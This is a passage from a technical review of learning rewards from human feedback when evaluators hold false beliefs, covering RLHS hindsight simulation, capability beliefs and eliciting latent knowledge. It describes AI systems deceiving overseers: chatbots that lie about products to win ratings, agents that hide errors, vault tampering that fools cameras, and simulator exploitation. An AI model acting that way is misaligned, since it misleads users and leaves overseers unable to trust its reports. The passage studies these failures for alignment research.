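2. The evaluator prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. They imagine the same policy and dynamics after every clip, and expect the same long-run pattern of events wherever the clip ends.

Given these axioms, there is a pair of functions $(R, V)$ whose bootstrapped returns reproduce all the evaluator's preferences between clips. In any such pair, $R$ ranks whole futures as the evaluator would. This holds even if the policy and dynamics the evaluator imagines don't resemble the real ones.

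The proof measures each reward against $\bar r$, the average reward per step in the imagined future. The evaluator's opinion of a clip is then

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[R(s_t,a_t) - \bar r\,\big] + V(s_T).$$

False beliefs can change only $V$ and $\bar r$. The learner discards $V$, and subtracting the same $\bar r$ from the reward at every step doesn't change the ranking of endless futures.

The requirement about long-run patterns makes $\bar r$ the same for every clip. It rules out an evaluator who thinks the robot in one clip has broken down for good while the robot in the other will keep working. Marklund and Van Roy show that adding fictitious states extends the theorem to some preferences that violate the second axiom, including preferences based only on partial return.

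They tested the method with two simulated evaluators, who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid and stay there. One believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. The learner recovered the same reward function from both sets of choices. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons, or about 600 per square, to reduce the typical error to 0.1, with rewards ranging from 0 to 1. That would be a lot to ask of people. Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots with 700 human comparisons, though they needed only a good policy, not an accurate reward for every state.

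Learning was slower when the evaluator's forecasts were large compared with the rewards. It was faster when both clips ended in the same square, because the forecasts then cancelled out. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) similarly compares whole trajectories that begin and end in the same state. Designers can't always arrange this, because in many tasks it is hard to bring the agent back to a chosen state.

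### Judging results or decisions

The theorem depends on people judging a clip by its results and prospects. Marklund and Van Roy show that if people instead judge decisions based on a false belief, none of the three models recovers the right reward.

Two clips from the row of squares can tell these evaluators apart. In the first, the robot moves from square 2 to square 1. In the second, it does the same and then bumps into the left edge, which leaves it in square 1. Someone who judges results will rate the second clip 1 lower, because the bump wasted a step. Someone who judges decisions and believes in the shortcut will rate the clips equally, since heading left was the right thing to try given that belief. A learner using the bootstrapped model will then infer that bumping into the edge carries no penalty.

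Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either way, depending on their training and on how researchers ask. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Showing people each clip's partial return or regret brought their choices closer to the corresponding model, and so did teaching them to calculate it. Changing only the question had less consistent effects. The teaching study had just ten people in each group. When participants moved to a new game, only those trained on partial return still followed their model more closely than untrained people did. The researchers had taught everyone the real rules, so the study doesn't show how people with false beliefs would respond.

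Real evaluators may also change their beliefs while they watch, but the theorem assumes those beliefs stay fixed. After seeing the robot bump into the edge and stay put, most people would stop believing in the shortcut. Marklund and Van Roy suggest modelling such updates in future work. Their theorem also assumes that the evaluator sees the clip correctly, so it does not cover cases where a robot hand only appears to hold a ball.

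The choice between these models matters little for most language-model training. As Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out, people usually compare single replies to a prompt, which removes most of the difference between the models. The choice should matter more as developers train agents on long tasks and ask people to judge parts of those tasks.

### What the evaluator thinks the agent can do

What happens after a clip depends on the agent as well as the world. The advantage model compares each action with what a perfect agent could achieve. In *SP3O*, Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026) consider this too demanding, because the evaluator may not know the best policy. In their model, people instead estimate how the policy they are watching would continue. The estimate can be wrong by up to a fixed amount, and discounting reduces the error's effect as clips get longer. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the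 error keeps 91% of its size after a 10-step clip and 37% after a 100-step one. In their experiments, though, clips could be too long as well as too short.

*A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when people misjudge the agent's abilities. In its example, a car can take a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer one away from it. The cliff road is better for a perfect driver. An evaluator who expects the car to drive perfectly after training will prefer a clip of it taking the cliff road. A car that learns from this preference but still makes mistakes may go over the edge.

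They replace the best policy in the advantage model with $\pi_{\text{belief}}$, the policy that the evaluator thinks the agent will have after training. The ideal belief is one that produces the most useful preferences, meaning those that lead to the best policy the agent can learn from the given clips. Suppose that the evaluator's estimate of one action's value differs from the ideal by $\delta$. Then

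$$J(\pi_{\delta}) \;\ge\; J(\pi_{\text{ideal}}) - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $J$ is a policy's expected return, $\pi_{\text{ideal}}$ is the policy learned under the ideal belief, and $\pi_\delta$ is the one learned under the mistaken belief. The error can make the agent switch to a worse action only if that action is worse by no more than $\delta$. In the worst case, the agent makes this mistake at every step, and $1/(1-\gamma)$ is the discounted number of steps. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the loss could therefore be 100 times $\delta$. The proof covers comparisons of single steps, made without noise, and an agent that can follow every preference exactly.

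Dandekar and colleagues then simulated an agent that crosses a seven-by-seven grid with cliffs and sometimes moves at random. The table gives the agent's average return after training on the choices of a simulated evaluator who assumed a particular rate of random moves.

| Rate the evaluator assumed | Real rate 0% | Real rate 10% | Real rate 30% | Real rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
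| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct belief gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception was the agent with 10% random moves, which did better when the evaluator thought it was perfect. Underrating the agent could also do more harm than overrating it. Any doubt about the perfect agent led to a loss of at least 4.4 points, compared with 1.1 points for believing the clumsiest agent was perfect. The cliff example shows only the risk of trusting an agent too much, so it leaves out the risk of trusting it too little.

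Dandekar and colleagues tested whether such beliefs affect real people's choices by asking 259 participants to compare clips of a simulated self-driving car. Some first watched a video in which the car drove well, some watched it drift across lanes and crash, and some watched neither. Everyone then judged 15 pairs of clips. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving, but one showed a faster choice, such as overtaking a slow driver, and the other a more cautious one, such as staying behind.

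After attention checks, 146 participants remained, and the analysis used 46 from each group. It counted only answers that participants gave with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash chose more cautiously than those who had seen good driving ($p = 0.015$). The effect was small, with a Cliff's delta of 0.31. If you picked one person at random from each of these two groups, the one who saw the crash would be 31 percentage points more likely to have answered more cautiously than the other person than to have answered less cautiously. Neither group differed significantly from the people who saw no video.

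The videos clearly influenced the choices, but they may not have done so by changing beliefs about the car. Seeing a crash might have made people care more about safety. Participants also wrote down which skills the car should learn, and GPT-4 gave lower safety ratings to the comments of those who had seen the crash. That supports the belief explanation but doesn't rule out the other one. The researchers did not train a car on these answers, so the evidence of how much harm the mistaken beliefs do comes only from the simulation.

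A learner using the bootstrapped model could account for some of these beliefs. If an evaluator doubts what the car will do after the clip ends, the doubt lowers $V$ without changing the reward, and the car can still plan a route that suits its real abilities. But $V$ depends only on the final state, and Dandekar and colleagues chose clips that would also make people think about how a learning car might handle the manoeuvre they had just watched. Someone may rate a successful overtake lower because the car could fail at the next one, and the learner would infer that they dislike overtaking.

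Dandekar and colleagues would rather correct evaluators' beliefs by showing them examples of how the agent currently behaves and updating those examples as training goes on. They add that the examples must be representative, because a developer who left out the failures could steer people's answers.

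## Giving evaluators a fuller view before they judge

A learner that allows for an evaluator's false beliefs has to know what those beliefs are. A developer can instead try to correct them, as Dandekar and colleagues recommended for the self-driving car. If evaluators know what the learner did and what happened as a result, the learner can use their judgements without adjusting for false beliefs.

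### Rating the advice after the purchase

A shopper asks a chatbot which of three televisions has 8K resolution. None does, but the chatbot says one does. The shopper buys it, leaves a good rating and discovers at home that it isn't 8K. The rating depended on the shopper's forecast of how the purchase would turn out, which the chatbot had just distorted. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) delay the rating to avoid this. After the conversation, a language model simulates what the shopper does next and how it turns out. The evaluator rates the conversation after seeing this outcome, and training proceeds as in ordinary RLHF or DPO.

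Their theorem concerns how far ahead the simulation has to run. Suppose that a Boltzmann-rational evaluator compares two courses of events after seeing $N$ further steps of each, and that the first is better by $\Delta G$ over the whole future. The probability of choosing the first then lies between

$$\sigma\big(\beta[\Delta G - \epsilon_N]\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \sigma\big(\beta[\Delta G + \epsilon_N]\big), \qquad \epsilon_N = \frac{\gamma^{N+1}(r_{\max} - r_{\min})}{1-\gamma}.$$

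Here $r_{\max}$ and $r_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible rewards, and $\epsilon_N$ is the most that events after step $N$ could matter. Each extra step multiplies $\epsilon_N$ by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and rewards between 0 and 1, $\epsilon_N$ is 9 with no simulation, 1.1 after 20 steps and 0.05 after 50. If $\beta = 1$ and the first course of events is better by 1, an ideal evaluator would choose it 73% of the time. After 20 steps of simulation, the probability of choosing it is only guaranteed to be between 48% and 89%, but after 50 steps it is guaranteed to be between 72% and 74%.

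The theorem covers only the length of the simulation. It assumes that the outcomes shown are correct. In this model, an evaluator with no hindsight ignores later rewards instead of forecasting them wrongly. The case against the lying chatbot therefore rests mostly on the experiments.

In the main experiments, Llama 3.1 70B played the customer, simulated the outcomes and supplied the ratings. Each customer had one absolute requirement and three products to choose from, and only the chatbot could see the products' features. Buying nothing was worth 0 and buying an unsuitable product was worth −1. A suitable product was worth the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable one scored 1. Liang and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. With immediate ratings, average satisfaction reached 0.97 on a scale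 from −1 to 1, while true utility fell to −0.71. With hindsight, satisfaction was 0.41 and true utility was 0.18. The contrast was similar with DPO and in simulations of restaurant recommendations and course advice.

Two hundred participants then each shopped with one of two versions of Llama 3 8B. They asked the chatbot questions, decided whether to buy, and rated the chatbot. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement and could keep or return it. Finally, all participants gave a second rating.

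| Ratings used in training | First rating (1 to 5) | Second rating (1 to 5) | True utility | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| After simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The first ratings are almost equal, so a developer who collected only those couldn't tell that one chatbot was costing its customers money. However, this study tested the finished chatbots on people using true facts about the products, so it doesn't show whether people would rate sensibly after seeing a simulated outcome. The evidence that Llama's ratings resemble people's comes from a separate check on ten shopping scenarios, where its preference matched the majority's every time.

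### When the simulator is wrong

Liang and colleagues argue that an imperfect simulator can still give good feedback, as long as its predictions don't depend on the chatbot's statements. The chatbot then gains nothing by trying to make the simulator's forecast more optimistic.

Suppose that a television lacks 8K. Lying about it leads to a sale worth −1, and honesty leads to no sale, worth 0. If the simulator wrongly shows a working 8K picture in a fraction $e$ of its runs, the lie looks worth

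$$e \times 1 + (1-e) \times (-1) = 2e - 1.$$

This is negative whenever $e$ is below one half, so even a simulator that is wrong 40% of the time makes honesty look better on average.

That calculation assumes that the errors are random. If the simulator is always wrong about one brand, recommending that brand always looks worth 1, and training will reward the chatbot for doing so. The chatbot can exploit the simulator's errors even though it can't create them. The robot hand exploited the camera angle in the same way, except that the error is now in the simulator.

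A simulator that shares the learner's errors is worse, because it confirms them. Suppose the walker asks a robot for directions, and the robot is the one that thinks the open bridge is closed. It advises taking the road and simulates the bridge route, showing her reaching a barrier and getting home after 10 minutes. If she trusts the simulation, she will praise the advice. Simulating more steps wouldn't help her, because the error comes at the first barrier.

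The closest experimental test was an easy one, because success in this shop depended on a short list of product features and so was much easier to predict than, say, the effects of a medical treatment. When Llama 2 7B simulated the outcomes of its own advice, true utility after PPO training was 0.12, compared with 0.18 for the larger simulator and −0.71 for immediate ratings.

Even a correct simulation can leave out something the evaluator needs to know. One customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at \$950 and \$770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one. The customer bought it and would have found that the racks adjusted, but could have learned about the extra \$180 only by seeing the products they hadn't bought. By the study's measure, this purchase was worth 0.81, when the customer could have had 1. Lang and colleagues'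 problem, that evaluators see only part of what matters, therefore remains, but it now arises after the conversation instead of during it.

### Where to spend a limited budget

Developers could avoid simulators by waiting for real outcomes or paying people to read complete logs, but both are slow and expensive. *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a second model to read the agent's full record and point out deception. A developer who relies on people has to decide how many judgements are worth the extra time and money.

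Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, studied this choice with yes-or-no questions about language and general knowledge. They assumed that a reliable answer cost \$1 and an unreliable one, from a small language model, cost 10 cents. They trained Llama 3 8B first on the unreliable answers and then on the reliable ones. The table gives the best accuracy they reached at each budget, averaged over three sets of questions.

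| Budget | Accuracy | Cheap answers, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| \$17 | 60% | 100% |
| \$65 | 70% | 100% |
| \$257 | 77% | 90% |
| \$1,025 | 82% | 30% |
| \$4,097 | 87% | 0% |

Buying only cheap answers worked best on a very small budget, buying only reliable ones worked best on a large budget, and a mixture worked best in between. At \$257, cheap answers made up nine tenths of the mixture but took only about half the money. They taught the model what kind of task it faced, but eventually more of them added little, and a reliable answer became worth its price. Larger models needed fewer reliable answers. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini reached 92% on a test of general knowledge after training on ten of them.

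This works best when the model already knows most of the answers and training only has to bring them out. Its effect is less clear when cheap evaluators share a false belief. If they all read an agent's report and never its log, every hidden failure will look like a success, however many reports they read. One of Mallen and Belrose's refinements might make things worse. They used the reliable answers on the questions the model was least certain about after training on the cheap ones, which raised accuracy with a \$257 budget from 77% to 79%. But a learner trained on a shared false belief would be confident that the hidden failures were successes, so this method wouldn't select them for checking. A random sample of logs would at least include some of these failures.

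### Evaluators who check and still get it wrong

Evaluators with time and information may still miss the truth if they start with the wrong idea. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, gave 106 freelancers 48 two-choice questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants saw GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and knew that GPT-4 was usually but not always right (it was right on 75% of the questions). They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half the participants also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to check.

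The suggestions did not help. Participants were right 73% of the time with them and 74% without. Experts thought that only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction. With or without suggestions, research made participants more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. This happened even in the second wave of participants, who received a \$15 bonus for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people who confirmed one claim in an answer took this as support for its conclusion. The research was still of some use, since confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong.

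Another ten people did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers. They also averaged 73%, but their scores ranged from 50% to 90%, and the best two beat all 106 people in the main experiment. Anyone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75%. The answers seem to have moved both strong and weak researchers closer to GPT-4's score, although ten people are too few to be sure.

These results make it less likely that the readers in Wen and colleagues' study made mistakes only because they had three minutes. They also suggest that giving people access to evidence is different from showing it to them. The shoppers in the hindsight study learned directly whether the product was suitable, whereas the freelancers had to find the evidence themselves and began by expecting GPT-4 to be right.

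Showing people the case against an answer may help more than extra time. In an earlier experiment by the same team, 192 people discussed four questions each with GPT-3.5. Their final answers were 71% correct, below the model's own 75%. Half of them had first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy, but they did better on the questions the model had got wrong. That comparison was exploratory, so it needs repeating.

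### When a helpful assistant limits what people see

A well-meaning assistant wouldn't always give the person a fuller view. Emmons and colleagues call an action *observation-interfering* if another action would have the same effects on the world but give the person a more informative view. One view is more informative than another if you could produce the second from the first by deleting or scrambling parts of it, but not the reverse.

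An assistant that shares the user's goals often has good reason to be open with them. Suppose it tries to install CUDA, with a 50% chance of success, on a machine where logging is off. The user must then decide whether to run an experiment, which is worth 1 if CUDA is installed and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so the user does nothing. With a log, the user runs it only if the installation succeeded, which is worth 0.5 on average. The assistant therefore turns logging on, unlike the agent that RLHF trained to hide its errors.

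The assistant has reason to interfere when it knows something that it can't say. In another example, a user asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA and will install one of them. The assistant can see which versions work with the user's other software, but it can only remove entries from the list, so it removes the incompatible ones. Someone who doesn't know the assistant's rule would learn less from the shortened list than from the full one, but someone who knows the rule learns more, because every version still on the list will work. Emmons and colleagues prove that if you judge the assistant's whole rule in this way, rather than its separate actions, there is always a best pair of policies in which the assistant hides nothing.

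An assistant may mislead a user to learn what they like. For example, a user may be choosing between two computers that both rely on ordinary processors, while the assistant wants to know whether this user generally prefers graphics chips. The assistant can make one of the computers look as if it has a graphics chip and watch which one the user picks. This gives the user a false belief for the sake of better choices later. Neither the user nor the assistant needs such tricks if the user can state preferences and the assistant can share what it knows.

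People's mistakes supply the last reason. A user must choose between two settings for a command. The wrong one is worth 0, and the right one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary gives only the better setting, so the user expects it to be worth 4. For a Boltzmann-rational user with $\beta = 1$, the average results are

$$\text{summary: } 4\,\sigma(4) \approx 3.93, \qquad \text{manual: } \tfrac12\,\sigma(1) + \tfrac12 \times 7\,\sigma(7) \approx 3.86.$$

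The summary works better because a user who doesn't know that the stakes are low chooses more carefully. This result depends on the Boltzmann formula, in which errors become common when little is at stake. The calculation doesn't include the length of the manual, which would matter to a real reader.

Emmons and colleagues also simulated a shopper choosing among five products, with an assistant that could hide some of them. When the assistant knew nothing the shopper didn't, hiding products only did harm. The more the assistant knew, the more it helped to hide products, until this removed too much of what the shopper knew. When the shopper chose almost at random, the assistant did best by hiding four products and so making the choice itself.

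Evaluators may be unable to tell whether an assistant shortened a list to help them or to fool them. Emmons and colleagues suggest that assistants could disclose when they are filtering and let users turn the filter off.

### Telling the teacher what the learner knows

The assistant with the CUDA list had no other way to tell the user which versions would work. A learner that can communicate may also be able to correct a teacher's beliefs about the learner.

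In *What Do You Think I Think?*, Callaghan, Simmons and Admoni (2026) asked people to teach a virtual agent a rule for sorting cards into two bins. Someone teaching a rule about colour may keep showing different colours and forget to show cards that would exclude a rule about shape. The agent estimates what the teacher thinks it has learned. When the teacher seems to be mistaken, the agent states what the teacher appears to be teaching and an alternative it hasn't ruled out. In an analysis of 30 participants, this feedback led people to choose more informative cards. The comparison agents could also make two statements at a time, so the amount of feedback alone is unlikely to explain the result.

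*ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (Mirenzi and Admoni, 2027) applies the idea to reward learning with several teachers. One family member shows a robot where the forks go, and another later shows it where the mug goes. The first then returns to teach it where the mug goes, unaware that it already knows. To prevent this, the robot shows the teacher two table settings and marks the one it already believes is better.

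They measure the waste in bits. Each comparison rules out some of the reward functions that the learner still considers possible, and ruling out a fraction $v$ of them is worth $-\log_2(1-v)$ bits. A learner that chooses its own questions can expect at most one bit from each, because it doesn't know the answers. A teacher who knows the goal can choose a comparison that rules out three quarters, which is worth two bits. Let $D$ be the number of bits the learner has gained without the teacher knowing. If the teacher expects a comparison to deliver $b^T$ bits, the number it really delivers, $b$, satisfies

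$$b \ge b^T - D.$$

A teacher who doesn't know that the learner has already had a two-bit lesson may repeat it and teach the learner nothing. Each missed lesson adds its bits to $D$, and a statement from the learner lowers $D$ by the number of bits of the teacher's error it corrects.

The learner can either summarise what it believes on average or pick the statement that should correct this particular teacher most. In one worked example with $D = 2$, the summary removes 0.68 bits and the tailored statement removes the full 2 bits. But to tailor a statement, the learner has to estimate what the teacher believes. It does this by assuming that teachers draw the same conclusions as it does and take in every statement, so the estimate would be wrong for a forgetful teacher.

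In simulations with four teachers taking turns and a 20-dimensional reward, a learner that asked its own questions needed about 32 rounds to come close to the true reward. It needed 16 rounds with teachers who always knew what it had learned, 19 with teachers who received tailored statements, and 22 with teachers who didn't know what it had learned. At this size, giving teachers summaries was no better than telling them nothing.

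In the human study, 101 participants taught a simulated robot where to put a fork, a knife and a cup around a plate. Each participant took turns with a simulated co-teacher, two rounds at a time, and couldn't see what the co-teacher had taught. The robot made no statements in some blocks of 16 rounds, gave summaries in some, and gave tailored statements in others. Participants had to put each statement into their own words or answer "not sure".

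Tailored statements brought the robot's final beliefs closer to the true reward than silence did, by 0.30 standard deviations of the within-participant differences, and closer than summaries did, by 0.24. Both effects were significant but small. Final beliefs also reflect the co-teacher's lessons, so Mirenzi and Admoni separately measured how much each participant's own teaching reduced the robot's regret. Tailored statements beat silence on this measure by 0.24 standard deviations, but their advantage over summaries was only 0.07 and could easily have been chance. A plain summary may therefore help a human teacher nearly as much, and the learner can give one without guessing what the teacher believes.

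## Asking the learner what it knows

The learner often has facts that the evaluator lacks. The agent that failed to install CUDA received the error message, but the user's log left it out. If the user could ask whether the installation had worked and rely on the answer, deceptive inflation would no longer raise the agent's reward. Unlike hindsight feedback, this wouldn't require anyone to simulate the outcome. But it is hard to train a learner to answer honestly when the evaluator can't check the answer. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) gave this problem its name, often shortened to ELK, where "latent" means hidden from the person who asks.

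### A diamond in a vault

*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* uses the example of a vault that protects a diamond. An AI system operates the vault's machinery, often in sequences too complicated for a person to follow. Part of the system, the *predictor*, takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the vault's camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose videos they like. A video may look perfect even if the actions replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

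Extra cameras would help only until the system found a way around them all. But the predictor can't correctly forecast that the camera will still show a diamond after the theft unless its calculations somehow reflect the tampering. Christiano, Cotra and Xu therefore add a *reporter*, a second output that uses those calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

People can train the reporter only on cases they understand, such as videos in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. Two very different reporters would answer all of those questions correctly:

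- A *direct translator* finds what the predictor has worked out about the diamond and puts it into human terms.
- A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

If the tampering is good enough to fool people, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone and the human simulator reports that it is safe.

Harder training cases don't fully solve the problem. Someone could operate the vault by hand, try to fool other people, and then label the videos truthfully. A reporter that copied an ordinary observer would get these videos wrong, but one that copied an observer who checks for every trick a person could invent would get them right. The second reporter would still miss a trick that relied on physics nobody understands.

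### Honest answers and true answers

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) turned this argument into theorems. They describe each situation with a *causal influence diagram*. Circles stand for facts about the world, a square for the learner's answer and a diamond for its reward. Arrows show what influences what, and an arrow into the answer means the learner sees that fact before answering.

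In the first diagram, a learner answers questions about the weather from a report that gives temperature, rainfall and wind speed. Sunshine has arrows to all three measurements because it affects them. The measurements have arrows to the answer, since the learner reads the report, and to the reward, since the developers read it too. No arrow runs from sunshine to the reward because the developers never see the sun. They can check an answer about temperature, but their feedback can't depend directly on whether the sun was shining.

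The main definitions are as follows:

- An answer is *truthful* if it matches the facts.
- An answer is *honest* if it gives the value that the learner considers most probable after what it has seen.
- A learner is an *evaluation simulator* if it gives the answer that the evaluator would consider correct.

A football referee who relies on a linesman's mistaken call is honest but not truthful. The same is true of a referee who overrules accurate linesmen because he wrongly thinks they have taken bribes.

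The theorems concern *robustly capable* learners, which find the best policy however their environment changes. If the wind gauge jams at zero and the reward depends on the real wind, such a learner will stop relying on the gauge once it finds out about the fault. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt had proved that a robustly capable learner must have an accurate model of how its environment works, under conditions that hold for most environments of a certain kind. Friedl and colleagues use this result to show that when a sufficiently capable learner has enough information to settle a question, its honest answer is the true one. Evaluators who can check the facts can therefore reward such a learner for honesty by rewarding true answers.

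### Mistakes that the learner can predict

In the example closest to everyday practice, a learner reads pieces of code and predicts whether each is correct. A human engineer judges the same code, and the learner earns 1 if its prediction matches the engineer's verdict and 0 otherwise. If the engineer could observe correctness directly, the diagram would have an arrow from correctness to the verdict. For code with subtle bugs, this arrow is missing because the engineer can't observe correctness and has to guess.

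The table uses invented numbers. The training set has 100 pieces of code, and ten of them contain a bug that appears only with very long inputs, which the engineer never tests.

| Code | Number | Engineer's verdict | Honest learner | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bug | 60 | Correct | Correct | Correct |
| Obvious bug | 30 | Incorrect | Incorrect | Incorrect |
| Bug with long inputs | 10 | Correct | Incorrect | Correct |

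The honest learner earns 90 points and the simulator earns 100. Friedl and colleagues' theorem for this case states that if the evaluator makes *learnable mistakes* in training, every robustly capable learner is dishonest and simulates the evaluator. A mistake is learnable if, given what the learner sees ($x$), the most probable verdict $E$ differs from the most probable truth $Y$:

$$\arg\max_y P(E = y \mid x) \;\neq\; \arg\max_y P(Y = y \mid x).$$

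Each assumption does a separate job in the proof:

1. Because the reward depends on matching the verdict, the best policy is to give the engineer's most probable verdict.
2. Because the learner is robustly capable, it follows that policy and calls the ten faulty programs correct.
3. Because the engineer's mistake is learnable, that answer differs from the most probable truth.
4. Because a robustly capable learner has an accurate model of the world, it believes that the programs are faulty. Its answer is therefore dishonest and not just wrong.

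Random slips have this effect only if the engineer makes them more than half the time. Suppose the engineer catches long-input bugs with probability $c$. The honest answer then earns an average reward of $c$ and the dishonest one earns $1-c$, so the honest answer earns more when $c$ is above one half. An engineer who misses 30% of these bugs still trains an honest learner, but one who misses 70% trains a simulator.

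The proof covers only the learner's answers in circumstances like those in training. Step 4 also requires that the answer affect nothing except the reward, so the engineer's verdict can't depend on the learner's answer. This excludes models that argue for their answers, like those that misled readers in Wen and colleagues' study.

Real learners may also fall short of robust capability in a helpful way. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Collin Burns and co-workers in which strong models learned from weaker models' labels and avoided some, but not all, of the weaker models' errors.

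### When every training label is correct

Without the ten programs that fooled the engineer, the honest learner and the simulator both earn 90 points out of 90, so we can't tell them apart by their training scores. In this case, Friedl and colleagues assume that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. They prove that if the training method is *indifferent* between robustly capable learners, it may produce the evaluation simulator instead of an honest learner.

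The proof compares the goal of giving the true answer with the goal of giving the engineer's verdict. The engineer makes no mistakes in training, so the same policies are best for both goals there. But the engineer would miss the bugs in some other code, where the two goals require different answers. A learner that always aims to give the engineer's verdict is perfect in training, so an indifferent method may produce it.

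Friedl and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralisation*, because the learner keeps its abilities in new circumstances but uses them for the wrong goal. In Bellot and colleagues' medical AI example, the observer knew the goal but couldn't tell which model of the disease the AI had learned. In goal misgeneralisation, the learner's model of the world can be entirely accurate while its goal remains uncertain.

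The theorem assumes indifference, meaning that, for all the developers know, training could produce either learner. The conclusion follows almost directly from that assumption. The theorem gives no probability that the simulator will emerge. It also proves less than Friedl and colleagues claim when they describe it as a limit on all feedback-based training that depends only on behaviour, because two learners can behave identically in training while the training algorithm finds one of them much more easily. The theorem does show that correct labels alone give developers no guarantee of honesty on questions where the evaluator would be wrong.

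### Does honesty carry over to harder questions?

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether methods that get true answers on standard questions still work when something else competes with the truth. They gave the model Llama 3.1 8B a set of maths problems, each with one right and one wrong solution. Some methods used a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. One probe learned from labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Others used no labels and relied on patterns such as consistency between contradictory statements.

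The researchers then added a line to each prompt in which a character agreed with one of the solutions, chosen at random. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Adding punctuation to one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and changing the tense by less than 2. Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods pick up whatever is most prominent to the model, and that an opinion is more prominent than punctuation. On a set of political statements, nearly every method followed the statements' political leaning more closely than their accuracy, even when the prompt was about accuracy.

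These results are worrying for ELK because an evaluator's opinion could compete with the truth in the same way. But the probe trained only on the sizes of numbers did surprisingly well at a task much closer to the code example. It ranked a safe sequence of computer commands above a malicious one 87% of the time with Llama 3.1 70B and 67% of the time with the 8B model, compared with 50% for guessing.

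Another test, in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026), used Chinese models whose developers had already trained them to censor political topics. The models usually gave false or evasive answers on these topics but occasionally answered correctly, so they had the knowledge. The researchers had GPT-5.2 generate questions on these topics, selected 90 that one of the censored models tended to answer inaccurately, and collected more than 1,500 relevant facts from an uncensored model. They then trained the censored models on examples of honesty unrelated to the censored topics.

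Training one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, to be honest raised the share of facts recovered from 26% to 73%. A fact counted as recovered if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it over ten answers. The new facts can't have come from the training examples. Training on ordinary conversations also made the models more truthful, so the honesty training may have worked partly by weakening the censorship. None of the methods tested removed all the false answers. A learner that simulates its evaluator might respond differently to honesty training, because it would give the same answers as an honest learner in all the training examples.

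### Training that favours the honest learner

The second theorem doesn't apply if developers can design training to favor honest learners. Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several ways to do this and, for each one, tried to find a case where it would fail.

One way to favour a reporter that translates what the predictor knows over one that simulates human answers is to penalise complexity. A human simulator needs a model of how people reason about everything in the video, whereas a direct translator only needs to locate a few concepts in the predictor. But if the predictor represents the world as individual atoms, the rule for finding a diamond among them could be longer than a model of a person. Another way is to penalise computation, since the direct translator can reuse conclusions the predictor has already reached. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" considers this more promising, although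 it fails if the human reasoning needed in training takes little computation to copy. Developers could also compare answers across similar cases to catch a reporter that mentions tampering only when people could see it, but a more sophisticated simulator could keep its false answers consistent.

Harris and colleagues tried to encourage honesty by telling the learner how good its evaluator was. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to check a user's answers to one-digit sums, with a simulated evaluator that gave some reward for accepting wrong answers. Each training prompt stated how suggestible the evaluator was. After training, the prompt described an evaluator who wasn't suggestible at all, a level that had never appeared in training.

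The model accepted 21.6% of wrong sums, compared with 47.9% after ordinary training on the same rewards. Its accuracy was 73.8%, compared with 51.5%. These figures are averages over nine training runs, of which six worked well and three left the model as likely to agree as before.

This was also a mild test because, for the less suggestible half of the simulated evaluators, rejecting a wrong sum already earned more reward than accepting it. The model could learn from the training rewards that low suggestibility goes with honest answers. Developers who don't know where their evaluators are mistaken would find it harder to write accurate labels.

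### Looking inside the learner

Neither theorem covers feedback based on what happens inside the learner. If developers could read the learner's beliefs directly, they could compare them with its answers and reward it for being honest. Friedl and colleagues leave this to future work, but other researchers have begun to test how much a model's internal activity reveals about its beliefs.

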